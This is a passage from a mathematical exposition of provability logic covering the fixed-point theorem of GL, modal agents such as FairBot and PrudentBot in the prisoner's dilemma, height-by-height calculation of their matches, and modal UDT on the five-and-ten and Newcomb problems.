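The sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem satisfies p ↔ (□p → q), with φ in place of q. The table shows that ψ is equivalent to □φ → φ, which is the theorem's assumption. We could not have used this equivalence to shorten the proof, because checking it relies on Löb's axiom. The equation p ↔ □(p → q) can serve the same purpose, and Visser and Litak (2024) use it in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* to adapt Löb's argument to a constructive logic.

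### Why there is only one solution

Two methods of solving an equation may produce different formulas, but GL always proves them equivalent. Suppose that φ(p) is modalized in p and that GL proves both H ↔ φ(H) and H′ ↔ φ(H′). Then, by induction on height, H and H′ have the same truth value at every world of every finite, transitive and irreflexive model.

Let w be a world of height n, and suppose that H and H′ agree at all worlds of height less than n, which is trivially true if n is 0. The truth value of a boxed formula at w depends only on worlds of lower height, so each boxed part of φ has the same value at w whether we substitute H or H′ for p. Since p occurs only inside boxes in φ, φ(H) and φ(H′) agree at w. H is equivalent to φ(H), and H′ to φ(H′), so H and H′ also agree at w. By induction, they agree at every world, so GL proves H ↔ H′ by Segerberg's theorem.

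This result covers only solutions written as modal formulas. The sentence [FB(FB) = C] is a statement of arithmetic about particular programs, so to replace it with a modal solution we need a version for arithmetical sentences. Barasz and colleagues prove one:

If φ(p) is modalized in p, and PA proves both ψ ↔ φ(ψ) and ψ′ ↔ φ(ψ′), then PA proves ψ ↔ ψ′.

Here ψ and ψ′ can be any sentences of arithmetic, and φ may also contain other arithmetical sentences. Barasz and colleagues derive the result from a theorem of GL, but Löb's theorem also gives a short direct proof, along the lines of one that Visser and Litak use:

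1. PA ⊢ □(ψ ↔ ψ′) → (φ(ψ) ↔ φ(ψ′)), because ψ and ψ′ replace p only inside boxes.
2. PA ⊢ □(ψ ↔ ψ′) → (ψ ↔ ψ′), from line 1 and the two equations.
3. PA ⊢ ψ ↔ ψ′, by Löb's theorem.

Since GL is arithmetically sound, the translation of the modal solution H also satisfies the equation in PA, and any sentence that satisfies the equation is provably equivalent to H in PA. For example, if PA proves that a sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, then PA also proves that it is equivalent to ¬□⊥, regardless of how the sentence was constructed.

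Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* puts existence and uniqueness into one formula. With ⊡A short for A ∧ □A, GL proves

⊡(p ↔ φ(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H).

Uniqueness requires PA to *prove* the equations, and it can fail if they are merely true. For example, p ↔ ¬□p is true when p is ¬□□⊥, because ¬□□⊥ is true and PA does not prove it. But PA does not prove ¬□□⊥ equivalent to ¬□⊥, since the two differ at height 1. The equation also fails at that height, so PA does not prove the equation either.

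Conversely, uniqueness implies Löb's theorem, by a trick Visser and Litak use in their constructive setting. Suppose PA ⊢ □A → A, and consider the equation p ↔ (A ∨ □p). The sentence A satisfies it, because □A implies A. So does ⊤, because PA proves □⊤. By uniqueness, PA proves A ↔ ⊤, and therefore A.

Löb's theorem does not guarantee in every setting that solutions exist. Kumasaka and Kurahashi study structures that have operations for provability and refutability but no ordinary negation or implication. They construct one that satisfies an abstract form of Löb's theorem but has no fixed point for refutability, so no element corresponds to a sentence equivalent to its own refutability.

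### How logicians found the theorem

Logicians knew that fixed points were unique before they could write them down. In *Speaking of Provability Logic* (2012), Smoryński recalls de Jongh telling him about work with Löb that included a proof of uniqueness. Smoryński suggested that an explicit solution should follow from Beth's theorem, which turns a condition with a unique solution into an explicit definition of that solution. De Jongh replied that nobody had proved Beth's theorem for this logic. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017) credits de Jongh, Sambin and Claudio Bernardi with discovering uniqueness independently.

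The route from uniqueness to a solution goes through *interpolation*. If GL proves A → B, there is a formula C, containing only variables that A and B share, such that GL proves A → C and C → B. Let E(p) be ⊡(p ↔ φ(p)). By uniqueness, GL proves

(E(p) ∧ p) → (E(p′) → p′).

An interpolant H for this implication contains neither p nor p′. So GL proves that E(p) and p together imply H. After renaming p′ as p, GL also proves that E(p) and H together imply p. Hence E(p) implies p ↔ H. In any finite model we can choose p's truth values from height 0 upwards so that the equation holds everywhere. H then has the same values as p, so H satisfies the equation too.

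Visser and Litak date de Jongh's two proofs of the theorem to 1974. One used Kripke models and the other used derivations, but he published neither. Sambin published a proof by derivations in 1976, with an algorithm for finding solutions, and Smoryński's proof from Beth's theorem followed in 1978. Lindström later gave a simple proof in *Note on Some Fixed Point Constructions in Provability Logic* and used it to show that Sambin's algorithm works. Lisa Reidhaar-Olson, a student of George Boolos, published another proof in 1990. In *speaking of provability logic*, Sambin (2012) recalls that Boolos found it clearer than Sambin's own. In *The fixed point theorem*, Boolos (2010) calls the result "the most striking application of modal logic" to the study of provability.

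Saitou and Noguchi checked the existence and uniqueness of fixed points in Lean, using interpolation. Their code can compute a solution from a formal derivation, but a person has to enter the derivation.

### Several equations at once

Two agents that reason about each other give rise to two equations, each of which may contain both unknowns. We can solve one equation for its own unknown, substitute the result into the other, and work back. Take

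- p ↔ □(p → q)
- q ↔ ¬□p

The calculation has four steps:

1. Solve the equation for p, treating q as an ordinary variable. The solution is □(⊤ → q), which is equivalent to □q.
2. Put □q for p in the equation for q, which becomes q ↔ ¬□□q.
3. Solve this by letting r stand for □□q. Then r ↔ □□¬r, so r is equivalent to □□⊥, and q to ¬□□⊥.
4. Put ¬□□⊥ for q in the result of step 1, so that p is equivalent to □¬□□⊥. Since ¬□□⊥ is false at height 0, putting a box in front gives a sentence that is true only at height 0. So p is equivalent to □⊥.

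Both equations hold for these values. Substituting □⊥ for p turns ¬□p into ¬□□⊥, which is q. The implication p → q becomes □⊥ → ¬□□⊥, which is false at height 0 and true at every other height. So □(p → q) is true only at height 0, as is □⊥, which is p. In arithmetic, p is false and q is true.

Kurahashi and Okawa extend this procedure to any number of equations by induction. *A primer on provability logic* adds that the solutions are unique, even among arithmetical sentences, so we can eliminate the unknowns in any order. The induction on height works as before, with all the unknowns treated together.

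An unknown may occur outside a box in some equations if we can list the unknowns in an order where the equation for each one is modalized in that unknown and in all earlier ones. Sierra Miranda and Studer use this condition. The pair p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬□p meets it, although q is outside a box in the equation for p. The pair p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p does not meet it in either order and has no solution.

The method also works when the equations involve provability in two different theories. Sierra Miranda and Studer consider logics with a box □₀ for one theory and a box □₁ for another. In each of these logics, □₀B(⊤) solves p ↔ □₀B(p), even if B contains both boxes, and the same holds for □₁.

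### When p stands outside a box

If φ is not modalized in p, an equation may have too many solutions or none. For example, p ↔ p leaves p undetermined because every sentence satisfies it, while no sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p in a consistent theory.

If p occurs only inside boxes, its values at lower heights determine the value of φ(p) at the next height, so we can work upwards from height 0. But if p occurs outside a box, the value of φ(p) at a height can depend on the value of p at that same height, which we are still trying to find. The diagonal lemma does not help with such occurrences, because by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic expresses the truth of p as a property of its code. If the lemma did apply to ¬p, PA would prove a contradiction.

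The condition is sufficient for a solution but not necessary. Visser and Litak point to earlier work that extends the theorem to formulas in which p may also occur outside boxes, provided that those occurrences are *positive*. In a formula built with "and", "or" and negation, an occurrence is positive if it lies under an even number of negations. One example is

p ↔ (p ∨ ¬□p).

The first p on the right is positive. Both ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are solutions, the latter because ¬□¬□⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The extended theorem therefore guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is unique.

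An equation can even have exactly one solution when p occurs negatively outside a box. Consider

p ↔ (¬p ∧ □p ∧ ¬□⊥).

At height 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so p is false. Every world above height 0 sees a world of height 0, where p is false, so □p, and therefore p, is false at the higher world too. Since p is false at every world, the only solution is ⊥.

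## Turning agents into modal formulas

FairBot's definition can be written as an equation that the fixed-point theorem can solve. Barasz and colleagues define a class of agents for which this works, called *modal agents*. A modal agent chooses its move based on what PA proves about how its opponent plays against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents.

### The definition

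An agent X is a modal agent of *level* k (the paper calls it rank) if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of levels below k and a modal formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ), with every variable inside a box, such that for every agent Z

PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

At level 0 there are no simpler agents to consult, so the only variable φ can contain is p. The opponent Z can be any agent, modal or not.

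In the following table, p means that the opponent cooperates with the agent, and q means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

| Agent | Formula | Level |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

The formulas ⊤ and ⊥ have no variables, so they meet the condition about boxes trivially. PrudentBot has level 1 because its formula refers to DefectBot, which has level 0. Arbital's *Modal combat* puts both of PrudentBot's conditions inside a single box, which makes no difference because PA proves a conjunction exactly when it proves both parts.

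Without the condition about boxes, the definition would allow an agent M that copies its opponent's move, so that [M(Z) = C] ↔ [Z(M) = C] for every Z. No formula of arithmetic can define such an agent. For any sentence σ, some opponent ignores its input and cooperates exactly when σ is true, and M would copy it. M would therefore define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

The definition mentions only the opponent's moves, but Barasz and colleagues prove that φ may also mention, inside boxes, the moves that X and the simpler agents make against Z. We can replace each simpler agent's move with that agent's formula. X's own move is then on both sides of the equivalence, and the fixed-point theorem lets us remove it from the right. For example, Slepnev's program looks for a proof that the two moves match. Its move r satisfies r ↔ □(r ↔ p), and replacing the r on the right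 with ⊤ gives FairBot's formula, □p.

### A match as a pair of equations

Suppose that X and Y are modal agents of level 0 with formulas φ and χ. Let p now be the sentence that X cooperates with Y, and q the sentence that Y cooperates with X. PA proves

- p ↔ φ(q)
- q ↔ χ(p)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p ↔ φ(χ(p)). Every q in φ is inside a box, so every p on the right is inside one too. The fixed-point theorem therefore gives a letterless solution H. By the uniqueness theorem for arithmetical sentences, PA proves p ↔ H, and hence q ↔ χ(H). X cooperates if H is true and defects if it is false.

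At higher levels, X's formula also refers to Y's moves against simpler agents X₁, …, Xₘ, and Y's formula refers to X's moves against simpler agents Y₁, …, Yₙ. In each of these side matches, a lower-level agent replaces X or Y, so the two players' levels add up to less than those of X and Y. We can therefore use induction on this sum and assume that PA proves every move in the side matches equivalent to a letterless sentence.

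1. By X's definition, PA proves [X(Y) = C] equivalent to φ([Y(X) = C], [Y(X₁) = C], …, [Y(Xₘ) = C]).
2. Replace each [Y(Xᵢ) = C] with its letterless equivalent.
3. Replace [Y(X) = C] with Y's formula, and replace each [X(Yⱼ) = C] in that formula with its letterless equivalent.
4. PA now proves [X(Y) = C] ↔ F([X(Y) = C]), where F is modalized and has no other variables. As before, F has a letterless fixed point H, and PA proves [X(Y) = C] ↔ H.

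Analyzing PrudentBot (PB) against FairBot (FB) also requires analyzing FairBot against DefectBot. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot's second condition holds, and PA can verify this. The remaining equations are [PB(FB) = C] ↔ □[FB(PB) = C] and [FB(PB) = C] ↔ □[PB(FB) = C], and the solution of both is ⊤.

The proof also shows that a modal agent's move against another modal agent doesn't depend on how their code is written. F is built only from the formulas of X, Y and the simpler agents, and contains no code numbers or other details of the programs. If a programmer rewrites X in another language and PA still proves the same defining equivalence, F and H stay the same.

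PA must *prove* the defining equivalence; its truth alone is not enough. Consider an agent W with the formula ¬□⊥ ∧ □p, the simplest member of a family that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot. Since PA is consistent, ¬□⊥ is true, so W cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The same is true of FairBot, but unlike FairBot, W defects against its own copy. The equation for that match is p ↔ (¬□⊥ ∧ □p). At height 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so p is false. Every higher world sees a world of height 0, so □p, and therefore p, is false at every higher world too.

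The rule that agents may consult only agents of lower levels guarantees that the induction ends. Barasz and colleagues compare the rule to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which sorts objects into levels to prevent circular definitions. The rule is stricter than necessary. If finitely many agents consult one another in a circle, their matches still give a finite system of modalized equations. The result for several equations in *A primer on provability logic* implies that such a system also has exactly one solution.

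### Opponents that behave alike

Two agents Y and Z are *behaviorally equivalent* if, for every agent V, PA proves [Y(V) = C] ↔ [Z(V) = C]. An agent X is *behavioral* if PA proves [X(Y) = C] ↔ [X(Z) = C] whenever Y and Z are behaviorally equivalent.

Every modal agent is behavioral. Suppose that X has the formula φ and consults X₁, …, Xₘ. PA proves

- [X(Y) = C] ↔ φ([Y(X) = C], [Y(X₁) = C], …, [Y(Xₘ) = C])
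- [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(X₁) = C], …, [Z(Xₘ) = C])

Since Y and Z are behaviorally equivalent, PA proves that each sentence inside the first φ is equivalent to the corresponding sentence inside the second. Replacing sentences with provably equivalent ones, even inside boxes, gives a provably equivalent result, so PA proves [X(Y) = C] ↔ [X(Z) = C]. Y and Z don't have to be modal agents themselves.

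The argument fails when opponents make the same moves but PA cannot prove it. DefectBot defects against everyone, and so does an agent with the formula □⊥, because □⊥ is false. A modal agent with the formula □¬p, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against it, cooperates with DefectBot. But it defects against the other agent, because PA does not prove ¬□⊥.

The programs of Howard and McAfee cooperate only with exact copies of their own code, so they are not behavioral. Barasz and colleagues call such an agent CliqueBot. Let CliqueBot′ be the formula "CliqueBot(x) and 0 = 0". PA proves that the two formulas agree on every input, so they are behaviorally equivalent, but they have different code numbers. CliqueBot therefore cooperates with CliqueBot and defects against CliqueBot′. Because modal agents are behavioral, CliqueBot is not a modal agent, and no modal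 formula describes it.

Howard's and McAfee's versions would defect against each other. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory.

Being behavioral also limits which agents a modal agent can exploit. JustBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so the two are behaviorally equivalent. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot, because it defects against JustBot while JustBot cooperates. But no modal agent can exploit JustBot. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent Z, then PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot. Since Z is behavioral, PA also proves that Z cooperates with JustBot, so Z does cooperate.

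### Why PrudentBot consults DefectBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. It would be simpler to avoid this without consulting a third party, but Barasz and colleagues prove that no level-0 agent can defect against CooperateBot and still achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot:

If X is a modal agent of level 0 and PA ⊢ [X(FB) = C], then PA ⊢ [X(CB) = C].

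Let φ(p) be X's formula.

1. PA proves [X(CB) = C] ↔ φ(⊤), because it proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X.
2. PA proves [X(FB) = C] ↔ φ(□[X(FB) = C]), because FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
3. By assumption PA proves [X(FB) = C], so by necessitation it proves □[X(FB) = C]. It therefore proves that this sentence is equivalent to ⊤.
4. Replacing □[X(FB) = C] with ⊤ in line 2 gives PA ⊢ [X(FB) = C] ↔ φ(⊤).
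5. From lines 1 and 4, PA proves [X(FB) = C] ↔ [X(CB) = C], and therefore [X(CB) = C].

The theorem assumes PA *proves* that X cooperates with FairBot. This covers every case of mutual cooperation, because FairBot cooperates only when such a proof exists.

A level-0 agent X can use only one fact about its opponent, which is how the opponent plays against X. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. In that case, X's formula φ cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, because PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. However, CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, while FairBot defects against it. PrudentBot's second condition checks how the opponent plays against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

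### Agents facing a decision problem

The same translation works for agents with more than two actions. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives such an agent one formula per action and requires GL to prove that exactly one of the formulas is true. An agent can also face a decision problem instead of an opponent. Let aᵢ be the sentence that the agent takes action i and uⱼ the sentence that outcome j occurs, where outcomes are numbered from best to worst. The problem consists of a formula for each uⱼ in terms of the agent's actions, and the agent consists of a formula for each aᵢ in terms of the outcomes.

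Only the agent's formulas have to be modalized. The environment may run the agent's program to find out what the agent does, but if the agent also ran the environment, neither computation would end. The agent therefore has to rely on proofs about the environment. Substituting the problem's formulas into the agent's formulas gives modalized equations for the actions, so each agent takes exactly one action in each problem.

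*A primer on provability logic* credits Slepnev with the proposal to state updateless decision theory in this form. The resulting agent, *modal UDT*, works as follows:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome j, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves aᵢ → uⱼ, take action i and stop.
3. If no proof turns up for any outcome and action, take a default action.

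*From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on turning such algorithms into formulas, starts with two actions and two outcomes. In that case we need only one variable for the action and one for the outcome. Let a mean that the agent takes action 1, and u that the better outcome occurs. If action 2 is the default, modal UDT becomes

a ↔ □(a → u) ∨ (¬□(¬a → u) ∧ □(a → ¬u)).

The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 gives the better outcome, or if PA proves this of neither action but proves that action 1 gives the worse one.

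In the five-and-ten problem, let a mean that the agent takes the $5 bill and u that it gets $10, so that u ↔ ¬a. Then a → u is equivalent to ¬a. Since ¬a → u is a tautology, the second case is impossible, and the equation reduces to a ↔ □¬a. Its solution is □⊥, which is false, so modal UDT takes the $10.

The agent that wrongly took the $5 relied on a true implication about taking the $10, but then did not take it. Modal UDT acts only on an implication about the action it takes, and since PA is sound, the outcome in that implication occurs. So if PA proves that some action leads to outcome j, modal UDT gets outcome j or a better one.

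However, PA may prove nothing useful. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take only that box. If modal UDT first considers taking only the closed box, it takes only the closed box at height 0, both boxes at heights 1 and 2, only the closed box at height 3, and its default action from height 4 up. Its actual choice is therefore the default action. PA does not prove that the agent takes only the closed box, so that box is empty. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is to take both boxes and nothing otherwise, while an agent that always takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000.

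The payoff in this problem depends on both the choice and what PA can prove about it. A decision problem is *provably extensional*, or fair, if GL proves that agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For every fair problem, some version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+n gets the best outcome any agent can get. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* explains that a strong enough consistency axiom suffices, because PA+n proves or refutes any given letterless sentence once n is large enough. PA+n can then prove which outcome each action leads to. Since PA+n is sound, no proof the agent finds earlier can lead it to a worse outcome.

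No single n is enough for all fair problems. For any version of modal UDT, we can construct a problem that gives the second-best outcome to every agent that takes the same action as this version does in the problem, and the best outcome to all other agents. By the fixed-point theorem, letterless sentences describe this version's action, so the problem is well defined and fair. This version gets the second-best outcome, although an agent that always takes some other action gets the best one. A version with a large enough n also gets the best outcome, but the same construction produces a new problem on which that version fails.

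## Calculating what two agents do, one height at a time

The fixed-point theorem reduces any match between modal agents to letterless sentences, but we rarely need to write those sentences out. Every variable in a modal agent's formula is inside a box, and a box's value at one height depends only on lower heights. We can therefore work out both players' moves at height 0, then at height 1, and so on. A player's actual move is the one it makes at all large heights. PA proves any result that holds at every height, and PA+n proves any result that holds from height n up.

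### The algorithm and why it stops

To calculate a match, write down the formulas for both players' moves and for the moves in any side matches they refer to. List every different box in these formulas, including boxes inside other boxes. Then:

1. At height 0, count every box as true and work out the moves.
2. At each next height, count a box as true if the formula inside it was true at all lower heights, and work out the moves again.
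3. Stop at the first height where every box has the same value as at the height below. The moves no longer change from there on.

The procedure always stops. A box that is false at one height is false at every greater height, because the formula inside it is false at some lower height. So each box can change only once, from true to false. The values of the boxes at a height also determine every move at that height, and therefore the truth value of every formula inside a box.

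Suppose no box changes between heights n and n + 1. A box is true at n + 2 exactly when both the box and the formula inside it are true at n + 1. Both have the same truth values at n + 1 as at n, so no box changes at n + 2 or at any later height. Until the values settle, each step makes at least one box false, so if there are k boxes, everything settles by height k.

The proof depends on a box taking account of *all* lower heights. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* describes PerseveranceBot, which looks only one height down and plays the move that would have beaten its opponent there. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the choices match. If both players use PerseveranceBot and start with heads, their choices cycle through HH, HT, TT and TH forever.

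PerseveranceBot beats every modal agent, because a modal agent's move stops changing above some height. PerseveranceBot is not itself a modal agent, but suppose we alter it so that above some height N it keeps replying to its opponent's move at height N. The altered version is a modal agent, and if N is large enough it beats every agent on any given finite list. So matching pennies between modal agents has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players choose their agents at random. Whatever probabilities one player uses, some finite list of agents has almost all of the probability, and the other player can beat every agent on that list.

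The bound also requires a finite number of boxes. *Infinite modal combat* considers agents whose definitions refer to infinitely many others. Even with such definitions, one cannot build an agent that cooperates at all large heights exactly when its opponent does. If one could, one could also build EpimenidesBot, which follows the opposite rule, and two EpimenidesBots could never settle on either move.

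### FairBot's matches

Let FB₁ and FB₂ be two differently written versions of FairBot. Each one's move is a single box around the other's.

| Height | 0 | 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| □[FB₂(FB₁) = C] | true | true |
| □[FB₁(FB₂) = C] | true | true |
| FB₁ | C | C |
| FB₂ | C | C |

Both boxes are true at height 0, so both agents cooperate there. Both boxes are then also true at height 1, and the calculation stops. The agents cooperate at every height, so PA proves that they cooperate. Löb's theorem gave the same result, but this calculation only required filling in two columns.

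Against DefectBot (DB), the only box becomes false at height 1.

| Height | 0 | 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| □[DB(FB) = C] | true | false |
| FairBot | C | D |
| DefectBot | D | D |

PA+1 proves that FairBot defects, but PA does not. FairBot loses nothing by cooperating at height 0, because height 0 represents the false hypothesis that PA is inconsistent.

FairBot can also exploit an opponent. One example is ContraryBot, whose formula is ¬□p. It cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

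| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □[ContraryBot(FB) = C] | true | false | false |
| □[FB(ContraryBot) = C] | true | true | false |
| FairBot | C | D | D |
| ContraryBot | D | D | C |

FairBot defects at height 1 and above, and ContraryBot cooperates at height 2 and above, so FairBot gets 3 and ContraryBot gets 0. Arbital solves the same pair of formulas and finds that ContraryBot's cooperation is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. This sentence is true and provable in PA+2, but Arbital describes it as false.

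### PrudentBot's matches

CooperateBot (CB) meets the first of PrudentBot's (PB's) two conditions because it cooperates with PB, but it fails the second because it also cooperates with DefectBot.

| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| □[CB(PB) = C] | true | true | true |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬[CB(DB) = C]) | true | true | false |
| PrudentBot | C | C | D |
| CooperateBot | C | C | C |

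The formula inside the third box is true at height 0, where □⊥ is true, and false at height 1. The box therefore becomes false at height 2, and PrudentBot defects from that height on. PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, but PA+1 does not.

PrudentBot cooperates at heights 0 and 1 and then defects. Stopping as soon as the moves repeat would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that PrudentBot cooperates. The calculation has to continue past height 1 because the value of □⊥ changes between heights 0 and 1.

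To work out PrudentBot's matches against FairBot and against itself, we first need to know how each opponent plays against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at height 0. PrudentBot does the same, because its first condition against DefectBot is □[DB(PB) = C], which is true only at height 0. The same table therefore covers both matches, where Z is either FairBot or a second PrudentBot.

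| Height | 0 | 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Z against DefectBot | C | D |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬[Z(DB) = C] | true | true |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬[Z(DB) = C]) | true | true |
| □[Z(PB) = C] | true | true |
| PrudentBot against Z | C | C |
| Z against PrudentBot | C | C |

The implication in the second row is true at height 0 because □⊥ is true there, and at greater heights because Z defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot's second condition therefore holds at every height, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for FairBot against FairBot. PA proves mutual cooperation in both cases.

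### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

If PrudentBot searched for both proofs in PA, its formula would be □p ∧ □¬q, where p means that the opponent cooperates with it and q means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. This version, PB′, still cooperates with DefectBot only at height 0, but that is now enough to prevent mutual cooperation between PB′ and its own copy.

| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
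|---|---|---|---|
| PB′ against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| □¬[PB′(DB) = C] | true | false | false |
| □[PB′(PB′) = C] | true | true | false |
| PB′ against PB′ | C | D | D |

Each copy defects from height 1 upward, and PA+1 proves this. PB′ defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that it does, so neither copy finds the second proof it needs to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note this loss of cooperation between copies.

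PB′ defects against every modal agent. At height 0 every box is true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against all opponents. To cooperate with a modal agent Z, PB′ would need PA to prove both that Z cooperates with PB′ and that Z defects against DefectBot. Both statements would then have to be true at height 0, which is impossible because Z makes the same move against PB′ and DefectBot there. PA+1 avoids the problem because the statements it proves need not hold at height 0.

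PrudentBot could use a theory stronger than PA+1 for its second condition. Suppose a version of FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. Its formula is □(¬□⊥ → p), so it cooperates with DefectBot at heights 0 and 1 and defects from height 2. The ordinary PrudentBot needs a PA+1 proof that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. No such proof exists, so PrudentBot defects against this FairBot from height 2, and the FairBot defects in return from height 3.

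If PrudentBot looked for the second proof in PA+2, it would find one, and the two agents would cooperate at every height. Barasz and colleagues remark that a stronger theory lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. Its first condition, which does not change, protects it from exploitation. With PA+2 in the second condition, PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot, but only from height 3 up.

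### Opponents that are too slow

FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it at every height, including height 0. Some opponents would return its cooperation but start too late. The agents in the WaitFairBot family are like this. The simplest one, with K = 0, is the agent W that defects against its own copy, and the general formula is

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → p).

The first part is false up to height K, so WaitFairBot defects against everyone at those heights. At any height n above K, it cooperates if its opponent cooperated at every height from K to n − 1. The next table sets K to 1 and compares two opponents, the ordinary FairBot and one that searches for proofs in PA+2.

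| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot against it | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot with PA+2 | C | C | C | C |
| WaitFairBot against it | D | D | C | C |

WaitFairBot defects at height 0, so the ordinary FairBot defects from height 1 on. Because of FairBot's defection at height 1, WaitFairBot never cooperates. The FairBot with PA+2 disregards heights 0 and 1, so it is still cooperating when WaitFairBot begins to, and both cooperate from then on. This FairBot is as hard to exploit as the ordinary one, because PA+2 is also sound.

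Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. They left out the proof because of its length, but comparing moves height by height gives a short one. If K is large enough, X defects against DefectBot at height K. Below height K, WaitFairBot makes the same moves as DefectBot against every agent. X's move at height K depends only on moves at lower heights, so X defects against WaitFairBot at height K too. WaitFairBot's box is then false from height K + 1 up, so WaitFairBot defects against X at all those heights.

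PrudentBot therefore can't be the best modal agent against every opponent, and neither can any patient version of it. Other opponents defect against PrudentBot because it is prudent. TrollBot cooperates with an agent exactly when PA proves that the agent cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Whether TrollBot cooperates with itself is an exercise on Arbital. TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot only at height 0, so it cooperates with a copy of itself at heights 0 and 1 and defects from height 2 onward.

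Barasz and colleagues generalize this obstacle. If two modal agents make different moves against the same modal agent, then there is an agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

### Using low heights as a signal

Moves at low heights earn no payoff, but an opponent can respond to them. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this in a game where a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay at 2, 1 and 0. The players would do best by taking turns exploiting each other, but the game has only one round. If they choose independently and cooperate with the same probability, the best probability is 4/7, which gives each an expected payoff of about 3.29.

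Modal agents can do better. Player 1 chooses at random between two agents:

- X₁ cooperates if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects.
- X₂ cooperates unless PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates.

Player 2 chooses between two agents that respond to the opponent's move at height 0:

- Y₁ has the formula □(□⊥ → p), so from height 1 it cooperates if its opponent cooperated at height 0.
- Y₂ has the formula □(□⊥ → ¬p), so from height 1 it cooperates if its opponent defected at height 0.

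At height 0, X₁ cooperates and X₂ defects, so player 2's agent can tell which of them it is facing. The match between X₁ and Y₁ runs as follows.

| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | C | C | D |
| Y₁ | C | C | C |

Y₁ cooperates permanently because X₁ cooperated at height 0. PA+1 cannot prove that Y₁ defects, so X₁ defects from height 2 onward and exploits Y₁. The other three matches also settle by height 2.

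| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁** | X₁ exploits Y₁ | Y₂ exploits X₁ |
| **X₂** | Y₁ exploits X₂ | X₂ exploits Y₂ |

If both players choose with equal probabilities, exactly one of them gets 10 in every match, and each expects 5. This is not an equilibrium, because player 2 could switch to DefectBot, which exploits both X₁ and X₂. The post fixes this with infinite sequences of agents that also check how the opponent plays against earlier members of the sequence. These sequences form an equilibrium in which each player expects 5.

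### Modal UDT in Newcomb's problem

In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor relies on PA, the agent *one-boxes* if it takes only the closed box and *two-boxes* if it also takes the open box, which contains $1,000. Let a be the sentence "the agent one-boxes". The closed box contains $1,000,000 exactly when □a is true.

Each of modal UDT's proof searches is a box (□) applied to a sentence such as "two-boxing yields $1,001,000", which means ¬a → (□a ∧ ¬a) and simplifies to a ∨ □a. The table lists the searches in order, from the largest of the four payoffs to the smallest, for an agent that tests one-boxing first at each payoff. It leaves out the searches for $1,000 from one-boxing and $0 from two-boxing because they repeat earlier ones.

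| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing yields $1,001,000: □¬a | true | false | false | false | false |
| Two-boxing yields $1,001,000: □(a ∨ □a) | true | true | true | false | false |
| One-boxing yields $1,000,000: □(a → □a) | true | true | true | true | false |
| Two-boxing yields $1,000,000: □a | true | true | false | false | false |
| Two-boxing yields $1,000: □(¬a → ¬□a) | true | true | false | false | false |
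| One-boxing yields $0: □(a → ¬□a) | true | false | false | false | false |
| Action | one | two | two | one | default |

At each height, the agent acts on the first true box in the column. Every box is false from height 4 up, so the agent takes its default action at all those heights. The agent two-boxes at heights 1 and 2, so PA does not prove a, and the closed box is therefore empty.

If the agent tests two-boxing first, the result no longer depends on the default.

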